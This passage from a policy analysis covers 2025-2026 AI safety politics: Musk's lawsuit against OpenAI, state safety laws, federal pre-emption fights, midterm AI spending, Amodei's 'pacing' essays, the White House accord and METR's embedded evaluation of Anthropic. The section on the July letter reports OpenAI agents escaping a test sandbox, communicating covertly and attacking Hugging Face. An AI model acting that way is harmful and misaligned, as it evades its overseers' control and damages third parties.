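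Musk's best-known interventions in AI policy during those months targeted OpenAI and were not about safety. He publicly claimed that the backers of Stargate, a data-centre project that Trump had just announced with OpenAI, did not have the money. The Wall Street Journal later reported that he tried to block a deal for OpenAI to help build data centres in Abu Dhabi unless xAI was included. Both projects went ahead.

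### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years. He first sued in early 2024 and brought the case again in federal court that August, the month he endorsed SB 1047. He claimed that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had taken his money for a charity that would develop AI for everyone's benefit, then turned the charity into a business. He accused them of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and accused Microsoft of helping them.

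Some safety advocates supported parts of his case. In December 2024 Encode, one of SB 1047's sponsors, filed a brief backing his request for an order to halt OpenAI's conversion. Twelve former OpenAI employees, including Daniel Kokotajlo, filed a separate brief in April 2025, arguing that non-profit control was essential to the company's mission. By then the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had refused the order but allowed the case to go to trial.

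On 18 May 2026, a jury of nine took two hours to find that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury's finding was only advisory, but the judge accepted it immediately and said there was so much evidence for it that she had been ready "to dismiss on the spot" (Fortune, 2026).

Under the verdict form, the jurors had to stop if they found that the deadline had passed, so they never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, the question that safety advocates cared about. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) reports that Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal. His complaint is fair as a point about what the verdict means, but deadlines apply to everyone, and he could have sued sooner.

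The case isn't over. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, which covers it into August 2026, explains that Musk can't normally appeal until the court has dealt with his other claims. He had asked for a separate final judgment on the first phase, but the court had not granted it, and he had not formally appealed. In the second phase, he and xAI accuse OpenAI and Microsoft of stifling competition, for example by restricting investors from backing rivals. The judge doubts these claims because competition in AI is fierce. OpenAI has countersued for unfair competition, and the court has appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole dispute.

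So what remains is a dispute about whether OpenAI harmed xAI's business. This matters much less to AI safety than the first phase did.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI's lawyers subpoenaed documents from Encode, the Midas Project (a small group that monitors AI companies) and several other non-profits that had criticised the company. OpenAI suspected that Musk was funding or directing some of them. Encode and the Midas Project denied taking his money.

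Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, argued that it was reasonable to ask who was funding Encode because Encode had entered the case on Musk's side. That is a fair reason to question Encode about its funding, but the Midas Project had taken no part in the case. OpenAI also demanded Encode's communications about SB 53, a bill Encode was then trying to get passed. Those communications were unlikely to show whether OpenAI had broken its promises to Musk. Even a small non-profit with nothing to hide may drop a campaign because it can't afford lawyers to respond to such demands.

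Tallinn's fund is a documented supporter of Encode. The group's president, Sneha Revanur, also sat on the FLI panel that gave xAI an F in 2026. The individual reviewers' grades are secret, but the F is some evidence that Musk was not secretly directing Encode.

### Computing power for Anthropic

On 6 May 2026, during the trial, Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, xAI's computing cluster in Memphis. The deal gave it over 220,000 chips. Anthropic badly needed them because it had planned for its business to grow tenfold in a year but was growing at an annual rate of 80-fold, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026).

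Musk gave a moral reason. Queenie Blog, a personal site, quotes a post in which he said he had met senior people at Anthropic and "No one set off my evil detector."

The deal also made commercial sense. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* explains that the cluster's mix of chips suited it poorly to training Grok, and xAI had moved its training to the newer Colossus 2. SpaceX was also about to go public, so a big paying customer was welcome. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026) notes that the companies did not disclose the terms.

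The deal strengthened OpenAI's closest competitor, which is also the laboratory with the best grade in FLI's index. It also put to work many chips that xAI was not using well, which probably sped up the race. Musk could have left them idle if he had wanted to slow AI down.

### Sincere ally or rival?

One reading is that Musk sincerely fears AI, as his long record of warnings suggests, but is inconsistent about it. He accepted the safety chapter of the European code when he could have refused the whole code, and in September 2026 he said on a podcast that "the danger of AI is very significant at this point". Legum (2026) quotes this remark with some scepticism in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* If Musk believes that others will build dangerous AI anyway, he might also think it safer to build it himself.

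The other reading is that Musk's safety advocacy mostly served his rivalry with OpenAI. OpenAI's lawyers argued this throughout the trial, and Musk denied it, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. His actions in Washington fit this reading, as does his renting chips to OpenAI's main competitor during the trial. In February 2025, he led a group that offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI. xAI separately accused OpenAI of obtaining its trade secrets, but a judge dismissed the claim, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*.

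The rivalry with OpenAI doesn't explain everything. Blocking Colorado's law would help OpenAI as much as xAI, and the missing model cards didn't hurt OpenAI. Both look more like the behaviour of an ordinary company that dislikes rules and is in a hurry.

They are also strong evidence against a lasting commitment. Fear of losing the race might explain why Musk builds powerful models, but it doesn't explain why he would release one without a safety report, which takes little effort to write. He could also have made xAI careful without anyone's permission. He probably does believe that AI is dangerous, but the belief has had little visible effect on how he runs his company. xAI's clearest improvements since 2025, such as a broader definition of catastrophe, came as it adapted to SB 53 and the European code. This is a good argument for the kind of law he endorsed in 2024, because even a developer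 who has warned about AI for years may not take precautions until somebody requires them.

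## Which laws and election campaigns united safety advocates with AI companies?

Between September 2025 and September 2026, California, New York and Illinois adopted five laws on AI safety. Anthropic endorsed at least four of them and OpenAI at least three. In 2024, OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and Anthropic had given it only cautious support.

Alliances between companies and safety advocates can be looser or closer. In the loosest, they take the same position separately, each for its own reasons. In a closer alliance, they publicly endorse the same bill together, and in a still closer one, they fund the same campaign. The closest is a binding commitment, which neither side can drop when it becomes burdensome. None of the alliances in these laws and campaigns went that far. Companies must obey the laws that cover them, but a company that endorsed one bill can still oppose the next.

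### What advocates gave up to pass SB 53

Scott Wiener tailored SB 53 to win over Newsom, who had vetoed his earlier bill, SB 1047, according to Bloomberg Law's *Newsom Signs First-in-US AI Safety Disclosure Requirements* (2025). Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The law requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report on those risks before releasing powerful new models, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The table compares it with SB 1047 and SB 315, which Illinois adopted in 2026.

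| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | No | No |
| Normal deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

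The advocates' biggest loss was SB 1047's ban on releasing dangerous models, which SB 53 left out. SB 53 requires developers to explain how they are addressing a danger, but lets them decide whether to release the model. It also caps fines at $1 million, while fines under SB 1047 would have risen with the cost of the model and could have reached tens of millions of dollars.

Some of these concessions came late. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also let developers send the state confidential summaries of risk assessments for models used only internally, instead of publishing the assessments. That last change was a significant loss for people who worry that an AI could escape or speed up AI research before its release.

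Encode and Economic Security California Action, which had both sponsored SB 1047, also sponsored SB 53, with the Secure AI Project. Unions and AI safety groups supported the bill, and Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reports that Anthropic was the only major laboratory to join them. OpenAI did not endorse it, according to Fortune (2025). The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and three other business groups opposed it unless it was amended.

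Anthropic (2025) said that SB 53 avoided the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. This was a little unfair to SB 1047, which had let developers write their own protocols. Anthropic's better argument was that without a law, competition would tempt laboratories to cut back safety work and disclose less. xAI's late and missing safety reports are an example of this.

### Audits in New York and Illinois

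New York's RAISE Act, written by state assembly member Alex Bores, also imposes safety, transparency and reporting duties on large developers. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says that the legislature had included an audit requirement, which disappeared during months of negotiations in which the industry had a lot of influence. Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) says instead that New York kept a single audit, due when a developer becomes large enough for the law to cover it. The first account is probably right, because Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls Illinois's audit requirement the first of its kind. So New York's advocates and the industry opposed each other on audits.

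Safety advocates won in Illinois when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. The House had passed it unanimously, and only five senators had voted against it. The law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models take enormous computing power to train. Each must hire an independent auditor every year. Most of the law takes effect in January 2027, and the audits start a year later (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

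Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the bill, and Secure AI helped shape it. It was opposed by three groups that represent technology companies: NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Chamber of Progress. They argued that nobody had yet agreed on how to audit an AI developer or on who was qualified to do it. The NYU center answers that auditors and companies have until 2028 to work this out, and that the law gives them a reason to start.

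The audit checks only whether a developer follows its own safety plan, so a company could pass with an undemanding plan and still release a dangerous model. Scott Wisor of Secure AI made this point himself and said he wanted outside evaluators to judge whether models were ready for release. Some existing plans are also too vague to audit. If a plan says that the company "may" consult outside experts, an auditor can't fault the company for not consulting them.

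OpenAI had a practical reason to support state laws it had previously resisted. Its representative told Illinois senators that the company still preferred federal rules, but that matching laws in Illinois, California and New York could set a national direction. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market. Wanting matching laws doesn't fully explain OpenAI's support, though, because Illinois added a yearly audit that neither of the other states required. AnIntent, a website relaying another site's report, says OpenAI had earlier backed a separate Illinois bill that would have protected laboratories from liability for catastrophes, which, if true, means the company was more willing to accept audits than lawsuits.

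### Two voluntary laws in California

Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 gives a state agency until 2028 to decide how to recognise "independent verification organisations", the law's term for auditors with particular expertise in AI risks. Legislators had dropped a new safety commission from SB 813 before the signing, although Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* says the law sets one up.

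SB 813 does not require any developer to undergo an audit, according to the final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), whereas SB 1047 would have required one every year. California now has a way to tell good auditors from bad ones, which may be most useful to companies that need an auditor for Illinois.

The non-profit Fathom sponsored SB 813. AI safety groups supported the bill and technology trade associations opposed it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Omidyar Network (2026), the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder, supported both SB 813 and AB 1405. The California Chamber of Commerce strongly opposed AB 1405. Its representative said that a register without clear standards would "breed distrust" of audits, Citizen Portal reports.

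Anthropic endorsed the two bills in August. OpenAI endorsed them only hours before Newsom signed them, after the legislature had voted, so its support can't have changed any legislator's vote. Both laws count as jointly endorsed, but they required very little of the companies.

Anthropic was by then asking for much more than this. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that the government should regulate advanced AI models somewhat like aeroplanes. Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would have to test the models, and the government could block a release. This is stricter than SB 1047, under which developers would have run their own tests before a release.

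### Do these laws favour large companies?

David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, thought Anthropic supported such laws to hurt its smaller rivals. In October 2025 Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, published an essay that compared AI to a mysterious creature. Sacks responded on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He called the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging start-ups. Clark found the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

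A week later Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys". Sacks accused Hoffman of funding "dirty tricks" against Trump, and Musk endorsed Sacks's side in one word. The year before, Musk had backed SB 1047, which was stricter than the laws Sacks attacked Anthropic for supporting.

The quarrel shows that technology investors disagreed about Anthropic, but it is weak evidence that they disagreed about regulation. Hoffman had money at stake because his firm, Greylock, had invested in Anthropic. He also praised OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, although OpenAI had not endorsed SB 53, and he was a major Democratic donor arguing with a Republican official. At most, he and the safety advocates took the same position separately.

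Sacks's accusation doesn't fit the thresholds in these laws. Like SB 1047, SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. SB 53's more detailed disclosure rules and all of SB 315 apply only to developers with over $500 million in revenue. A start-up that builds an app on another company's model has no obligations under either law. Sacks may have had other state laws in mind. States enacted 131 AI bills in 2025, by the CCIA's count, and some of them do affect small companies.

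There is less good evidence on compliance costs. The CCIA's best-known estimate is that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that the CCIA's economist expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on his assumptions about adoption and doesn't measure the cost of a safety plan or an audit.

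If the plan, the reports and the audit cost a developer $5 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.01% for one that earns $50 billion. These laws could therefore give the largest developers a small advantage over medium-sized ones. Anthropic also says that it and several other laboratories already did most of what SB 53 requires. A newcomer would have to start from nothing, but one that earns $500 million a year can afford to write a safety plan.

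An early version of SB 813 is a much better example for Sacks. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that it would have allowed private organisations to certify AI models. If a certified model hurt somebody, the court would have presumed the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. A rich company could have bought a legal defence that its poorer rivals couldn't afford. Legislators removed this rule, and under the final law an audit is only one piece of evidence.

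### Who wanted Congress to override the states?

Pre-emption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Republicans in Congress first attempted it through a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban. Anthropic had opposed it, as had Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee who was "instrumental" in defeating it, according to the Associated Press article *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). A second attempt at pre-emption also failed.

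Trump then acted without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that a president has no power to cancel state laws. In March 2026 the White House published a plan for Congress. The *Los Angeles Times* article *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026) reports that the plan would have let states keep general laws against fraud and harm to children, but not regulate how companies develop AI.

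The large technology companies and their trade associations lobbied for a single national standard. EPIC, many Democrats and some conservatives opposed pre-empting state laws, including the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia, a conservative who wants his state to require safety plans. Anthropic would prefer federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, but it didn't want Congress to block state laws while offering nothing in return. Blackburn and EPIC shared this view but had little else in common with Anthropic, so this was the loosest kind of alliance.

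Two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, tried to trade pre-emption for safety rules. Their June 2026 draft would have barred states from regulating AI development for three years. In return, the largest developers would have needed an outside audit every six months and faced fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A developer that ignored the rules for a month could have owed $30 million, far more than under any of the state laws. But the main federal duties would have expired with the ban on state regulation unless Congress renewed them. Fiefia objected to the ban's length, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

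The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, was narrower. It would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, which are the main areas that SB 53 and SB 315 cover.

After the November elections, Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum, or "floor". If Congress required an audit every two years, for example, Illinois could keep its yearly audit, but a state that required one every three years would have to meet the federal standard. Safety advocates would keep what they had won, but technology companies would still face different rules in different states, which they had hoped pre-emption would end. Obernolte had not agreed to the change by 1 December, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, so Trahan may have to go ahead without her Republican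 partner.

### The 2026 midterms

AI companies and investors also fought over regulation in the 2026 congressional elections, mostly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums to influence elections. Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were the main donors to Leading the Future, which wanted light federal regulation instead of a patchwork of state laws. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that the group's main committee disclosed raising $50.3 million in its official filing, while the group claimed $125 million for its whole network in 2025.

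Public First supported candidates who wanted stricter rules. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that Public First's fundraising arm had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. The spending and results in the table come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The figure for Public First's spending comes from the group itself.

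| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 (85%) | 10 (59%) |
| Spending divided by candidates backed | $1.1 million | $3.7 million |

Leading the Future's better success rate doesn't mean much, because many of its candidates were in safe seats. Most of the candidates it backed in riskier races lost. The biggest of these losses was that of Republican senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, whom committees linked to the group had spent $4.8 million to help (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*).

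The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act and was seeking the Democratic nomination for a House seat in New York. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million supporting him, but he lost in June. Public First also gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, and Wiener won a seat in Congress. Manny Rutinel, who co-wrote Colorado's AI law, also won a seat.

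Leading the Future defeated Bores but lost further donations from two backers as a result. OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman, the company's president, backed out of giving another $25 million. OpenAI had endorsed the Illinois audit law that spring while Brockman was funding the other side, and in this case its employees did more for AI safety than its official endorsements did. Ron Conway, an investor who had apparently lobbied against SB 1047, also said he would give the group no more money.

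Leading the Future also had trouble getting the policies it wanted from politicians it supported. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now the governor-elect of Florida, who then endorsed state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. According to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026), it had also backed Obernolte. Shortly afterwards, he and Trahan proposed audits every six months.

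Public First probably can't take much credit for November's results either. Only 5% of the two networks' direct spending went to contested races in the general election, according to an analysis by The Intercept that HR NEWS reported. Democrats won both houses of Congress in a year when two-thirds of voters told pollsters that AI would do society more harm than good, so candidates who favoured AI rules would have done well without Anthropic's money.

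Still, Public First is the clearest case of safety advocates and an AI company funding the same campaign. Anthropic's roughly $40 million is remarkable because AI companies rarely pay for campaigns to restrict them. The money also makes the advocates easier to attack, because critics who agree with Sacks can now point out that an AI company paid for half of their campaign.

It is unclear whether Moskovitz or Tallinn contributed to Public First. NDTV Profit names Amodei and "other AI safety advocates" as its funders, but neither NDTV Profit nor Scripps News gives a full list. Musk spent more than $445 million on the elections, about seven times as much as Public First, including about $224 million to help Republicans in Texas.

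The new Congress will have at least 259 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, so an AI safety bill will need at least four Republican senators even if every Democrat supports it. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each house, including 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House.

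## Did the 2026 calls to slow down create a lasting alliance?

In 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI said they supported slowing the development of frontier AI, which some safety advocates had wanted since at least 2023. But the accord that most of the industry's leaders signed at the White House that September doesn't limit the speed of development. The closest cooperation so far is between Anthropic and one non-profit, METR.

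### The Hugging Face attack and the July letter

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from an isolated test environment and found an unauthorised way to communicate with one another. The attack lasted several days, and hundreds of agents eventually joined in, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems*. Nobody was hurt, but safety advocates could now cite a real case of AI agents attacking a company without instructions to do so.

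On 28 July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Dario Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark among the signatories. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, as Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, although Anthropic had not signed the 2023 pause letter. The number of signatures soon reached 1,224.

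The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research. This was much less than asking for a pause. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools for slowing down if that ever becomes necessary. The proposal resembles Buterin's idea of building a brake before anyone has to use it.

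Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, so the letter was not a revolt against management. A company can easily endorse a letter that asks someone else to create a way to slow down. Still, the signatories publicly admitted that no laboratory could slow down alone without falling behind, which makes it harder for their employers to claim that competition will keep AI safe.

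### Amodei's three steps

Staff pressure on Anthropic increased in September. Jacob Coxon resigned on the 8th and put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at 10%. The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, gave a higher figure and acknowledged that the company had no plan for aligning superintelligence, according to Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*.

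On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

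Amodei still thinks that a pause made little sense in 2023. The models of that time couldn't deceive people or carry out attacks to any great extent, so he thinks researchers would have learned little from studying them. Current models can do both, and he believes that an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the danger. By pacing he does not mean halting training. He wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe and to let outsiders confirm it. He proposed three steps:

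1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. They check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because rivals can't legally agree on everything.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can check what the other is doing.

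Anthropic committed only to the first step of its CEO's three-step plan. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development and said OpenAI would also adopt embedded evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

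Musk replied, "Dario is right," but added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding a model would not address what worries Amodei most, because the company could still use it to build the next one. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also running on an unreleased model. So Musk approved of the essay but doubted that companies would follow its main recommendation.

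### The case against slowing down together

Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, argued that companies could act on their own and already had reason to. He is partly right, because a model that attacks strangers is bad for business, and Anthropic let evaluators in without an agreement with its rivals. But a company's own losses may be far smaller than the harm its model does to others. It may also be willing to spend two months making a model safer only if its competitors do the same.

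President Trump rejected a slowdown because, he said, "whoever wins AI wins". Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia supplies chips to most of the industry, also disagreed with Amodei, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Alberto quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly.

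Amodei gave the newspaper some grounds for this. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he backed restrictions on selling advanced chips to China in the same essay. He wants to preserve America's lead so that its companies can slow down without falling behind. But a government losing access to chips has little reason to believe that its rival wants to slow down for everybody's sake.

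The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that pacing would help Anthropic and other established companies and hurt newcomers. Amodei wrote that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is also what members of a cartel want. The charge is more convincing for audits and licences than for a speed limit on the most advanced models, because companies further behind could keep catching up until they reached the limit.

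An AI company might also want regulation because complying with it could be a defence against lawsuits, as it would have been under a provision that legislators removed from California's SB 813. But Amodei writes that obeying AI legislation should not protect a company from liability, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

### The White House accord

Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to four layers of control:

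- They will monitor what their models can do during training and use, and prevent them from hacking into systems.
- An internal team will check that these controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator will check them as well.
- A committee of independent directors will receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new legal requirements, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement names no common auditor or standard testing method. A company could therefore choose a lenient auditor and an easy test and still comply.

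Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step". It suits his position, since the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. The signatories also promised to meet and set common standards, and acknowledged that it might later make sense to turn these steps into law.

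The government has also kept its options open. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a new "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, who must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Trump announced the force on 4 October, so its report is due around the start of February 2027.

### Amodei's proposed law

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's flotation, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still thinks a full pause is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. He also denies that Anthropic is hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, a strategy close to the "Plan C" that Buterin had criticised that month.

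The table compares Dario Amodei's principles with the accord. Its details come from Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), which is hostile to him, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

| Amodei's principle | What the law would require | Nearest promise in the accord |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment before a company trains a new frontier model or uses it internally; public disclosure of serious incidents | Monitoring by the company |
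| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders; the government can block training, internal use or release | An outside audit, with no power to block anything |
| Embedded evaluators | Employee-like access | An outside evaluator, with no set level of access |
| A limit on self-improvement | Possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model can help build its successor | None |
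| Pacing the frontier | Safety thresholds that a company must meet before it advances its models further | None |

The waiting period could slow development a good deal. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, or about one every six weeks. If each had helped build the next, a 60-day wait would have more than doubled the time between them. The company could still have used older models during the wait, so the slowdown would have been smaller than that.

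Amodei's proposals are stricter than a draft bill that Anthropic had shown to a few congressional offices and that leaked to the press. The draft would have required the Commerce Department to ask a federal court to block a dangerous model, and it would have overridden some state laws. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the company wanted only narrow pre-emption of state law and would revise the text. Mowshowitz quotes the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and still finds the draft unacceptable.

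In Part 2, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says federal rules should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed. But safety advocates have reason to watch the bills the company's lobbyists circulate as well as his essays.

Congress was already considering a narrower proposal, the FRONTIER Act. It would let the government suspend the development or use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*. Other legislators want to go further than Amodei. Congressman Greg Casar responded to Part 2 with "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." He and Senator Bernie Sanders have introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently.

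### What the evaluators were allowed to see and say

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can remove narrow categories of information, and METR can publicly object to a removal without revealing the removed information. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* adds that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

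These terms are better than the ones METR had a month earlier. In September, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 without payment, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before both organizations published it. But other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's claims about chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's approval to publish.

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks the comparison works against the company. He argues that banks get whole teams of examiners and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Bank examiners also work for the state, whereas Anthropic chose METR and could presumably end the arrangement.

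Anthropic requires its evaluators to be financially independent of it, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. METR, which refuses money from the laboratories, seems to meet this condition. Accenture, whose AI business Faculty is another evaluator, is a more doubtful case. The American Conservative claims that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years. If that is right, Accenture would risk a great deal by publishing a harsh report, even if most of the money is for other work.

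METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published its most important findings on 5 November. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said this project began well before the embedded evaluators and is separate from them, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The project therefore shows what deep access can reveal, but not yet how well Amodei's first step works.

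METR's estimate that Anthropic had doubled its speed is rough, and the true pace could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times that of March 2024 to October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate that about 80% of the increase came from using AI. If both estimates are right, Anthropic would have been only about 20% faster without AI.

METR was also willing to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

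Readers can't check most of this for themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was protecting confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That reason is sensible, and it will apply to nearly everything the public most needs to know about the pace of AI. Mowshowitz, who praised the promise of employee-like access, thinks the laboratories have not fully kept it.

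### Did Anthropic slow down?

Most of the acceleration happened before Amodei's September essay, so METR's findings don't prove that he broke his word. Anthropic says it has since delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

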